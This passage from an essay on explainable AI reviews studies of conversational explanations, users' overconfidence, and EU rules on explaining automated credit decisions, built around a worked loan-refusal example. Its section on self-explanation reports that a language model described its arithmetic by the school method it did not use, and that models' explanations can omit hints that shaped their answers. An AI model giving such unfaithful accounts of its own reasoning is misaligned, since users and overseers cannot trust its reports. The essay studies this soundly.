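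Pythia did check understanding to some extent. After explaining mutation to a third pair, it asked whether they understood mutation's role. They laughed, admitted to each other that they weren't sure, and typed a request for more detail. Klowait and colleagues chose these scenes to illustrate patterns in their recordings and didn't test what anyone had learned, so the study can't show how often such a check succeeds.

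### Questions about a single prediction

In *Informing Design and Research Concerning Conversationally Explainable AI Systems* (2026), Berman and Howes recorded people explaining individual AI predictions to each other, which is closer to the case of the refused loan. Participants rated ten short music clips, and a statistical model used the ratings to estimate five personality traits, including openness and agreeableness. Participants then chatted in writing in pairs. One person in each pair saw the other's results, along with charts of how the model had reached them, and had to explain the results to the other.

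The model for each trait was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

$$P(\text{upper half for the trait}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots)}}$$

Each $x$ describes one aspect of the person's taste, such as a preference for acoustic music, and each $\beta$ is a weight that is the same for everyone. In a made-up example, the weight for openness is 0.8 for acoustic music and −0.5 for loud music. A person who scores 1.5 on acoustic music and 1 on loud music gets 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, which the formula turns into a 67% chance of belonging to the more open half of the population.

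An explainer can support this result with a fact about the person ("you like acoustic music"), which corresponds to an $x$, or with a general rule ("people who like acoustic music tend to be open"), which corresponds to a $\beta$. Explainers often gave only the fact, and listeners seemed able to supply the rule themselves. But some explainers stated rules outright. One told the listener that openness was strongly related to acoustic music, then added that the listener had shown a preference for it.

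A rule applies to everybody, so these explainers accounted for one result by describing how the model works in general. Explaining a decision may therefore be more like explaining a device than it seems.

But a neural network may have no such rules. The same input can raise one person's result and lower another's, depending on their other inputs. Berman and Howes cite earlier work suggesting that methods such as SHAP and LIME can't generally recover rules from these models. If a chatbot turned a SHAP value into the sentence "your short loan period counted in your favour", many applicants would infer that a shorter period is always better, which might not be true for that model.

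Explainers also corrected false assumptions in listeners' questions. One listener asked why the test had found them neurotic, and the explainer pointed out that the score of minus 1.2 was below the median. Another, who listened to a lot of heavy metal, asked whether loud, fast music was linked to the score. The explainer answered that the listener seemed to prefer slower, quieter music. The listener laughed and said this was the complete opposite.

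The heavy metal fan was presumably right about their own taste, since the model had only ten ratings to go on, but was wrong about what the model had inferred. An explainer who says "the system thinks you prefer quiet music" corrects that false assumption and gives the listener an inference to dispute, whereas "you prefer quiet music" just sounds wrong. Berman and Howes cite a review of 15 conversational XAI systems, none of which could detect and correct a false assumption in a question. Systems that offer only a menu of questions hardly need this ability, but systems that let users type their own questions do, because those questions can contain any assumption.

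Listeners also often wanted to know what the traits meant. One asked whether a low score on agreeableness was a bad quality to have. Nobody needs to ask this about a hollow piece in Quarto!. The question is about Relevance, and it can't be answered from a chart of inputs.

These findings rest on 35 dialogues produced by 74 participants, and only 13 of those dialogues dealt with explanations of the predictions. Many participants came from a university, and little was at stake for them. Berman and Howes present the patterns as things that can happen in such conversations and make no claim about how common they are.

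### Explainers who don't know the mechanism

Some explainers in that study made things up, even though they had a simple model and accurate charts. One attributed a listener's low neuroticism to a lukewarm opinion of death metal, although the model had no information about death metal. Another explained a high openness score by citing imagination and creativity, but these words came from the definition of the trait. A third misread a chart and told the listener that their openness was low because they didn't like loud music, although the model had scored them as liking it. The listener said that none of the clips had seemed loud, but then accepted the explanation.

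Other explainers admitted they didn't know. One listener asked whether specific answers had led to the results, and the explainer said the tool showed only the combined result of the answers. The listener replied that this made things a lot clearer. It probably did, because it ruled out a wrong idea of how the system worked.

The explainers here could have found most of the right answers on their screens, but *What do you base that conclusion on?* (Berman, 2026) describes a case in which explainers couldn't. In 2020, the Swedish public employment service introduced a neural network that predicts whether a jobseeker will find work within six months and recommends what support to give. For each person, the tool lists ten factors that influenced the assessment, such as the length of unemployment and the city of residence, but not how they influenced it. One caseworker said in an interview that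 it was sometimes impossible to understand what had decided the outcome when somebody got a no.

This caseworker is like someone who has to teach Quarto! from a list of the pieces, without the rules. He can say what the tool is for, but he can't begin with a confident account of how it works, as most explainers of Quarto! did. If he tries anyway, he may well fill the gaps with his own ideas about the job market, as the music explainers did with death metal. A jobseeker would find it hard to detect such guesses because they would sound reasonable.

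The companies that build AI systems have a similar problem. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that developers don't understand how models do most of the things they do. Useful explanations are still possible. Kieras and Bovair's participants managed by knowing which control affected what, and a jobseeker doesn't need to know every weight in a network. But the Swedish tool didn't even show caseworkers which way each factor had pushed the recommendation.

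### Conversation, confidence and judgement

When a system gives advice, enabledness consists largely of knowing when to follow it. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested whether explaining the advice in conversation helps people do this. In their experiment, 306 people judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Some got no explanation of the advice. Others could explore explanations on a dashboard, including SHAP values and the smallest change that would reverse the prediction. The rest got the same kinds of explanation from one of three chatbots. Two used buttons and menus, and one of these also compared the reasons for the model's prediction with the user's own. The third ran on GPT-4 and let people type freely.

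| Explanation | Correct final decisions | Switched to the AI's answer when only the AI was right | Kept their own answer when only they were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Chatbot with buttons | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| Chatbot with buttons, comparing reasons | 64% | 52% | 26% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 63% | 48% | 11% |

Every kind of explanation made people agree with the AI more, but the groups did not differ significantly in how many decisions they got right. People who saw explanations gave up their own correct answers far more often. Those with the GPT-4 chatbot did so significantly more often than those with the dashboard, but not than those with the simpler chatbots.

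Someone who accepted all the advice would have been right 70% of the time, which is better than any group did, so agreeing with the AI more often isn't foolish in itself. But it is worrying that the explanations don't seem to have helped people tell good advice from bad, which is the main reason for giving them. The last column is a rough measure, because the advice was wrong for only 30% of the ten loans, which gave each person at most about three chances to keep a correct answer when the AI disagreed.

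The paper's abstract reports that people understood the system better with a conversation than with a dashboard, but its tests showed no significant improvement. On one measure, the GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the other groups that got explanations. This measure compared the three factors that people said had influenced their own decision with those that most influenced the model. A person who understood the model perfectly but disagreed with it would score poorly, so this result is weak evidence that the GPT-4 chatbot harmed understanding.

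He and colleagues suspect that the explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth. That would fit the results, but they did not measure the illusion directly. People may also have trusted the AI more just because it had an answer to every question.

Explanations can have this effect without any conversation. In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 37.0% of the time on their own and 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answer. After also seeing an explanation, they were more confident but were right 48.8% of the time. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) suggests one reason. Its participants often didn't look closely at the explanations, especially when the AI agreed with what they already thought. Misleading suggestions easily swayed participants with no AI experience, even when their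 first choice had been correct.

Language models can also leave people overconfident about subjects other than AI. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, had 85 people use a chatbot to learn an academic concept and solve a logic puzzle. Some used an ordinary chatbot, and others used one of three versions designed to make them think more for themselves. After learning the concept, users of the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5 but scored 1.90 out of 3 when a researcher graded their answers. On the puzzle they averaged 1.40 out of 4, and people whose chatbot gave hints did significantly better.

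The groups' scores on the concept didn't differ significantly, so the advantage of the other designs is clear only for the puzzle. The experiment also had no group that learned without AI, and people might have been just as overconfident after reading a clear textbook page.

Some of the evidence is positive. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations changed neither people's confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI. On a scale from 1 to 7, average confidence was 5.78 without an explanation and 5.78 or 5.70 with one, depending on the kind. So explanations don't always make people more confident. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) reports that people who weren't AI experts understood a standard XAI explanation better, and accepted and trusted it more, after discussing it with a chatbot.

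That result is compatible with the loan experiment. A conversation may teach someone to read a chart of SHAP values correctly without helping them judge whether the prediction is right. Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, argue that the conversation around an explanation is essential to making it effective. Conversation does seem to change what people do, but in the loan experiment it didn't improve their decisions.

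In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated XAI charts with and without an explanation written by a language model. With the explanation, they rated their own understanding 0.35 points higher and their trust 0.26 points higher. As with the chatbot that Fichtel and colleagues tested, higher ratings don't show that people learned more.

### When the system explains itself

When someone asks a chatbot "why did you say that?", the chatbot is both the explainer and the thing explained, unlike the board game Quarto!, which can't explain its own rules. The chatbot might seem ideally placed to know the answer.

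Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, adds 36 and 59, and compared this with the model's own account. They found two processes running in parallel. One estimates that the answer is near 92, and the other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that it ends in 5. Together they produce 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method taught in school.

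Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, another small model, both add in unfamiliar ways. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes how Llama adds by manipulating circular representations of numbers. Llama uses the same mechanism to work out which month comes six months after August.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from texts written by people, but had to develop its own method of doing them. "Carry the 1" correctly explains why the answer is 95, and a child could learn from it, but it doesn't describe what the model did. Someone who used it to predict the model's mistakes might expect the model to forget to carry the 1, as a pupil might, even though the model's method doesn't include that step.

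A language model can give fluent explanations without reliable access to the facts about itself. People aren't always right about their own reasons either, but the people who explained the game Quarto! at least knew its rules.

The problem extends beyond arithmetic. According to *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), models' explanations of their decisions are often plausible but sometimes systematically fail to describe the factors behind those decisions. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains that this can happen because the model produces its explanation in a separate computation after answering, and nothing guarantees that this computation uses the information that led to the decision.

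Suppose a hint in a question changes a model's answer, but the model doesn't mention the hint when it explains the answer. The model may have made up a plausible explanation from the answer alone, or information about the hint may have shaped the explanation without appearing in it. Both possibilities produce the same text, so researchers can tell them apart only by examining the computation inside the model. Users who see only the text can't tell which happened.

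Training may improve models' explanations of themselves. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* tests whether models can learn to describe their internal workings, and whether they do this better than other models trained to describe those same workings. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that several such studies found this advantage, but disputes that it amounts to introspection. A model already works with its own internal representations, while another model first has to learn to interpret them, so some advantage is to be expected.

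The name for this ability hardly matters to someone who needs an explanation, as long as the descriptions are accurate. The harder problem is that the descriptions cover internal features and causes, which interest researchers. A rejected applicant would still need someone to translate them into what counted against the application and what would change the result.

### Explanations that serve the owner

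The people who explained Quarto! had good reason to be honest, since their task was to help the listener win. But a bank that turns down a loan may prefer to give a reason the applicant can't easily contest. A video service earns money while people keep watching, so it has little reason to explain how to get fewer suggestions.

In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) studied how much an explanation alone can change people's opinion of a system. Participants watched three robots cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch supplies for stranded explorers. The robots took the same steps and differed only in how they explained them. One gave reasons in ordinary language, another described its actions without giving reasons, and the third displayed the numbers that determined its choices.

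People with and without a background in AI both trusted the numbers more than was warranted, and those with a background were more inclined to do so, so expertise doesn't reliably protect against this mistake. Because the robots behaved identically, any preference among them had to come from their explanations. An owner could likewise make a system seem more trustworthy by changing its explanations without improving the system itself. Ehsan and colleagues warn that such effects could allow harmful manipulation of trust.

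The experiment shows that people are vulnerable to manipulation, but nobody in it was trying to mislead anyone, so it provides no evidence about how often owners exploit this vulnerability. A more direct test could give two groups the same faulty decisions, with explanations written to serve either the owner or the user, and count how many people in each group object. For now, the possibility of manipulation is a reason to be cautious about applying findings from friendly explanations to commercial systems, since a company could use a good partner model to find out either what a customer needs to know or what the customer won't notice.

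### The German project from 2026 to 2029

The Paderborn and Bielefeld researchers are moving from games to digital artifacts. Paderborn University's *Co-constructing duality-enhanced explanations* describes a project that runs from January 2026 to June 2029. Heike Buhl and Carsten Schulte lead the team, which includes Michael Schaffer and Lutz Terfloth. The DFG, Germany's national research funder, supports the project.

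The researchers plan to analyse how people explain digital artifacts to each other, including how explainers monitor listeners' interest in Architecture and Relevance, and how they use speech and gesture to help listeners. They will also examine how explainers adapt to the listener's social role and the goal of the explanation. The goal may well matter a lot, because someone who wants better suggestions from a recommender needs to know different things from someone who wants to complain about it. The researchers hope to develop guidelines for explanations that connect Architecture with Relevance and follow the listener's interests as they change.

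This should help show whether people still start with the parts when the mechanism is hidden and listeners may not know or agree on what the thing is for. But the explainers in the planned analyses are people, and the project description mentions explanations with XAI only for the long term.

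## What should designers of AI explanations do differently?

The new German project may eventually produce guidelines for explaining digital artifacts. For now, the most specific advice comes from two papers by the same researchers, who studied people explaining Quarto! and then suggested what AI systems should do. They didn't test the suggestions on an AI system, so it helps to work through a case.

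Suppose a bank's scoring system turns down a woman's loan application. An average applicant scores 62 points, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 60. Three facts raise or lower the score.

| | Average applicant | This applicant | Rule | Effect on her score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €2,500 | €2,800 | 1 point up per extra €100 | +3 |
| Other debts | €2,000 | €6,500 | 2 points down per extra €1,000 | −9 |
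| Age of account | 5 years | 1 year | 1 point up per extra year | −4 |

She therefore scores 62 + 3 − 9 − 4 = 52. If the bank sends her only the last column, she gets the kind of list that SHAP produces. She can correctly say that her debts counted most against her, so she has some comprehension. But she can't work out how much debt to pay off, because the list leaves out both the pass mark and the rule. She might decide to let her account get older, since that costs nothing. Four years of waiting would bring her to 56.

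### Connect the mechanism to what the user can do

Terfloth and colleagues recommend explicitly linking Architecture to Relevance. A linked version of the refusal might read:

> We lend to people who score at least 60 points. You scored 52, mainly because you owe €6,500 elsewhere, which leaves you less money to repay a new loan. If you owed €2,500 or less and nothing else changed, you would score at least 60. If the €6,500 is wrong, you can send us proof and an employee will review the decision.

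Their experiment only modestly supports this advice, because the advantage of linked explanations was fragile and may not have come from the links. Kieras and Bovair's control-panel experiments more firmly support a narrower rule, that explanations should include the facts that let people work out what to do.

By that rule, the figure of €2,500 is the most valuable part of the letter. The remark about having less money for repayments is also a link, since it gives the purpose of counting debts. It won't help the applicant get a loan, but it may help her object. If her parents are paying off the €6,500, the debt doesn't reduce what she can repay, so the bank's reason doesn't apply to her.

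The €2,500 figure has to come from the scoring system itself. Anyone who knows the rule in this example can calculate it, but in a neural network the effect of a debt may depend on everything else about the applicant. The bank would then have to rerun the model on her data with lower and lower debts until the model's answer changed. A language model that wrote the letter from the list of points alone might well invent a plausible figure.

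Terfloth and colleagues also warn that engineers will probably write explanations that focus mostly on mechanism unless a project makes Relevance a requirement from the start. They infer this from how much people talked about Architecture when explaining a board game, which is very different from engineers explaining their own software. But the lists that XAI methods produce support the warning.

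### What should an AI explanation open with?

The letter opens with the score, much as people explaining Quarto! open with the board and pieces. Terfloth and colleagues defend that order, arguing that listeners need to know the parts before they can understand the strategy. But in the same paper, they tentatively advise the opposite order for AI systems. An explanation would first tell users what the decision means for them and what they can do, and then show feature weights or decision paths.

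Listeners in the experiment mixed the two sides more evenly in what they said when the explainer had covered Relevance. Terfloth and colleagues infer from this that mentioning Relevance early, even briefly, may change how users engage with the technical details that follow.

But explainers in the linked group spent most of the first third of their conversations on Architecture, so their listeners didn't hear much Relevance early. Those listeners still ended up with nearly the same mixture as listeners in the Relevance group. Judging by these conversations, Relevance can come later and have the same effect.

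The opening didn't predict understanding in the linked group either. But explainers in that group mostly opened with Architecture, so we can infer little from this result about linked explanations that open with Relevance.

The other evidence for opening with Relevance is also weak. People say that an explanation should start with what a thing is for, but starting there didn't help them learn when McCarthy and colleagues tested it. Schaffer and colleagues suggest that the purpose of games was arguably an ideal starting point for their explainers, who probably skipped it because everyone knows what a game is for.

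That reason doesn't apply to the refused applicant. She knows what a loan is for, but not whether the refusal is final or what she can do about it. She also needs less Architecture than a Quarto! player does, because the player can't use advice on which piece to hand over without knowing about the pieces, while she can understand "you can apply again once you owe €2,500 or less" on its own. She may also stop reading after two lines.

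A bank's refusal letter should probably open with the decision and the applicant's options, then give the score. An inspector checking whether the system treats people fairly may want to read how it works first. Both orders take the same number of sentences, so the bank can test them against each other cheaply.

### When to start, switch and stop

Unlike a letter, a chatbot can adapt to its reader. Schaffer and colleagues recommend that an AI system keep a model of what the user knows and wants to know, covering both Architecture and Relevance. They give the example of a medical system, which a doctor, a student and a patient would each use for different reasons. TRR 318 similarly concludes from the experiment with 72 participants that explanations should fit users' interests and leave them able to act.

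The evidence is better for tracking knowledge than for tracking interests. Computer experts gave more effective advice when they saw a layperson's accurate self-rating of knowledge. There is no comparable result for interests, because the experiment with 72 participants measured what explainers said, and the listeners already knew the game. A more detailed user model may not add much, since the Quarto! program that also estimated expertise and attentiveness did not do significantly better than the version that tracked only knowledge.

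Schaffer and colleagues also derive some rough rules for using such a model.

| What the system observes | What it should do |
|---|---|
| The user is very interested and knows little | Start explaining |
| The user doesn't yet know enough, or asks for more | Continue |
| The user's interest shifts | Change the focus, or switch between Architecture and Relevance |
| The user's interest stays the same but their knowledge stops growing | Explain the point again |
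| The user knows enough and shows no further interest | Stop |

They present these as possible indicators, based on what nine people said about explaining a board game. We don't know whether a system that followed them would explain any better. The rules are mostly common sense but difficult to apply.

For instance, if a user wants to leave before learning enough, the second rule would have the system continue anyway. Schaffer and colleagues partly deal with this by allowing a system to stop despite known gaps if the user won't need the missing details. A designer still has to decide what counts as enough for a given task. For the loan applicant, enough could mean that she knows what she can do next and has checked the data about her. She doesn't need to know why the bank deducts two points per €1,000 instead of three.

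The rules also fail when a user has a false belief. Someone who wrongly thinks she has understood asks nothing more and seems to know enough, so the system stops explaining. To catch the mistake, it would have to ask her to use what she has learned.

### The refusal as a conversation

If the applicant types, "Why did you turn me down?", a chatbot that followed the rules might start explaining because she is clearly interested and knows nothing about the system. It would first tell her that she can ask for a review, or apply again once she owes €2,500 or less. It would then add that she scored 52 and needed 60, mainly because she owes €6,500.

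She asks whether a higher salary would help. This is still a question about how the score works, so the chatbot continues explaining the score. It says that her income has already earned her three points, and that she would need another €800 a month to reach 60 by raising her income.

Then she asks whether every other bank will refuse her too. She now wants to know about the consequences rather than the mechanism, so the chatbot explains that this is the bank's own score and that other lenders may decide differently.

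Next, she says that €6,500 can't be right. The chatbot repeats that debts lower the score, and she says again that she doesn't owe that much. Her interest hasn't changed and she has learned nothing new, so the chatbot explains the figure differently. It lists the debts that make it up: €2,000 on a credit card and €4,500 on a car loan. She replies that she paid off the car loan in the spring. The chatbot tells her that she would score 61 without that loan, and explains how to send proof and ask an employee for a review.

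Before it stops, the chatbot asks what she plans to do. She says she will send the letter confirming that she repaid the car loan, and she has no more questions. If she had said she would wait for her account to get older, the chatbot would have had a reason to continue.

This imaginary chatbot uses the applicant's answers much better than the one Fichtel and colleagues tested, which checked understanding more often but did not improve it. Current models might be able to hold such a conversation, but a bank would have to test whether they can.

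### Invite questions, and objections

The applicant supplied the decisive fact in that conversation. The bank's records still listed the car loan, so no partner model built from them could have predicted her objection.

The explainers whom Schaffer and colleagues interviewed rarely foresaw questions about Relevance either, which is a good reason to invite such questions. *Do Explainers Perceive the Explainees' Specific Interests and Knowledge?* describes it as encouraging for XAI that explainers can notice an interest when the explainee shows it openly. A chatbot can probably do this too, for example by recognizing that "will every other bank refuse me?" is a question about consequences.

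An empty text box is little help to someone who doesn't know what to ask. The bank could put a few questions next to it, such as "Which debts did you count?" and "Is this decision final?" These would prompt her to check the data even if the €6,500 figure hadn't seemed odd to her.

Luo, Studer and Dastani (2025), in *Tailoring explanations through conversation*, formally model an explainer that learns about the listener's background through conversation and tailors its explanations to it. They prove that the conversation ends with the listener finding the original claim justified, provided a suitable explanation exists. This stopping point is more precise than the one in Schaffer and colleagues' rules. But if the claim is that the bank was right to refuse the loan, a system shouldn't aim for the applicant's agreement, because in the example she was right to keep objecting.

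### Let people try things out

Some people who explained Quarto! thought that listeners could learn how to act in a given position only by playing. Schaffer and colleagues therefore suggest that an AI system could let users try things out once it has explained what it can. The bank could offer a form in which the applicant changes her figures and sees the new score. If she lowers her debts to €2,500, she gets 60. If she changes the age of her account to five years, she gets 56, so she can see that waiting won't be enough.

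The support for this is indirect, because the interviews recorded what explainers believed about practice and did not test its effects. Trying things out can also mislead people. In the study with the hotdogs and cats, one pair decided that a reset button had locked in their settings, and nothing corrected them. A loan form is less risky because the applicant can see the result at once. It should still warn her that the score is an estimate, since the bank may change its rules before she applies again.

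### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to an explanation of sorts when a computer makes a significant decision about them without human involvement. They can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing. These topics roughly correspond to Architecture and Relevance.

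A bank might not avoid these duties by buying a score from another company. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what the information must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found that this didn't let her understand how her score was produced. The information even suggested that her credit was very good, although the firm had rated her as unable to pay.

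The Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm actually applied. The main purpose of this right is to let people give their view of a decision and contest it. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must also be able to understand how it used them. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result.

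The judgment doesn't cover lists of points, but the list in the example would probably fail. Unlike "equal weighting", it names the kinds of data used, but the applicant can't learn from it which debts the bank counted, how the points led to a refusal or what would have changed the outcome.

The linked letter is better because it includes the €2,500, the sort of information the Court suggested. However, it mentions only her debts, and the system also used her income and the age of her account. Miller found that people prefer explanations with one or two causes, but the law requires the bank to make clear which data it used. The bank can do both by giving the main reason first and adding a sentence such as "We also used your income of €2,800 and the age of your account, which is one year."

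The applicant also needs to see the debts behind the total. According to the Court, the right to check one's data comes from a different part of the same GDPR article, the part that gives people access to their data. A designer who treats the explanation and the data as separate requests might leave her with a clear explanation of a calculation whose inputs she can't check.

The bank may worry that the letter or the try-out form gives away its scoring formula. The Court ruled that a company can't refuse to explain just by citing a trade secret. The company has to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The law can therefore still protect the formula, and the judgment doesn't require a form that lets people explore the whole system.

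Consumer loans now have more specific rules. Article 18 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) gives applicants the right to a clear explanation of any credit assessment that uses automated processing of personal data, including the assessment's logic and its effect on the decision. Applicants can also give their own view and ask the lender for a review. If the lender refuses the loan, it must tell them that the assessment was automated and how to contest it. Under Article 48, EU countries have had to apply these rules since 20 November 2026. The letter's last sentence, on asking an employee for a review, is therefore part of what the law requires.

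### What better explanations cost

The linked explanations of Quarto! took about three minutes longer than those about Architecture alone. The applicant can read the list of points in seconds and the letter in perhaps half a minute. The conversation takes several minutes, which is longer than many people will want to spend. Germany's new credit rules also cover small loans and buy-now-pay-later purchases, according to the consumer advice centre Verbraucherzentrale NRW in *Neues Kreditrecht ab 20. November 2026*. Someone buying shoes in instalments may just want to pay another way. A short letter with an optional conversation would suit both these applicants and those who want a fuller explanation.

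A partner model also requires data about the user. When the applicant asks whether every bank will refuse her, she reveals that she is worried, and a lender could use this to offer her a more expensive loan. The Court noted that the GDPR's duty to inform people also covers personal data that a company generates itself. This probably includes a chatbot's estimates of what she knows and wants, in which case the bank would have to tell her about them.

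Designers can limit the problem by deleting the model after the conversation and keeping it away from staff who set prices or sell loans. They can also collect less information about users. A short self-rating was enough to help the computer experts, and the applicant may not even need that if she can ask questions.

The most serious risk is that a good explanation can make a bad decision more convincing. Suppose the applicant had forgotten about the car loan. The linked letter would describe the calculation accurately, give a sensible reason for counting debts and tell her what to do, and she might start saving to pay off money she doesn't owe. A list of points would have left her puzzled, and she might have phoned the bank to complain. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, people who saw explanations more often gave up their own correct answers.

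The blog essay *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that three German researchers have shown that the most popular explanation methods can't reveal whether a decision was wrong. The example shows one way this can happen. A list of points divides up whatever score the system produced, so the points still add up to that score when €4,500 of the debt doesn't exist. The bank can reduce this risk by listing the individual debts and asking the applicant to check them before it gives her any reasons.

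### Test what applicants can do

Asking applicants whether they like the letter won't reveal this problem, because people may like a convincing explanation of a wrong decision. Terfloth and colleagues recommend that researchers focus less on whether users understand a system's reasoning and more on whether they can make informed decisions. They cite Sokol and Flach, who argue that judging an explanation requires considering what the user needs to accomplish.

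Their own experiment supports this to some extent, since the linked explanations seemed to improve enabledness but not comprehension. The studies of AI advice support it more strongly, because explanations in those studies often raised people's confidence or agreement without improving their decisions.

A bank could test its letters on volunteers before sending them to customers. Each volunteer would get a refusal and a folder of the fictional applicant's papers, including bank statements and loan letters. In half the cases, the papers would show that the bank had made a mistake, such as counting a loan the applicant had already repaid. Some volunteers would see the list of points, some would read the linked letter, and others would talk to the chatbot. The bank would then count how many contested the mistaken refusals, how many accepted the correct ones, and how many chose a change that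 would raise the score to 60.

Volunteers have less at stake than real applicants and may read the papers more or less carefully, so the bank should also track which real refusals people contest and how often a review overturns them. Even so, the test with volunteers could separately measure how well the linked letter helps people follow the system and how well it helps them notice the system's errors, which a satisfaction survey would mix up. For example, the letter might help people find a change that works but lead them to contest fewer of the mistaken refusals.
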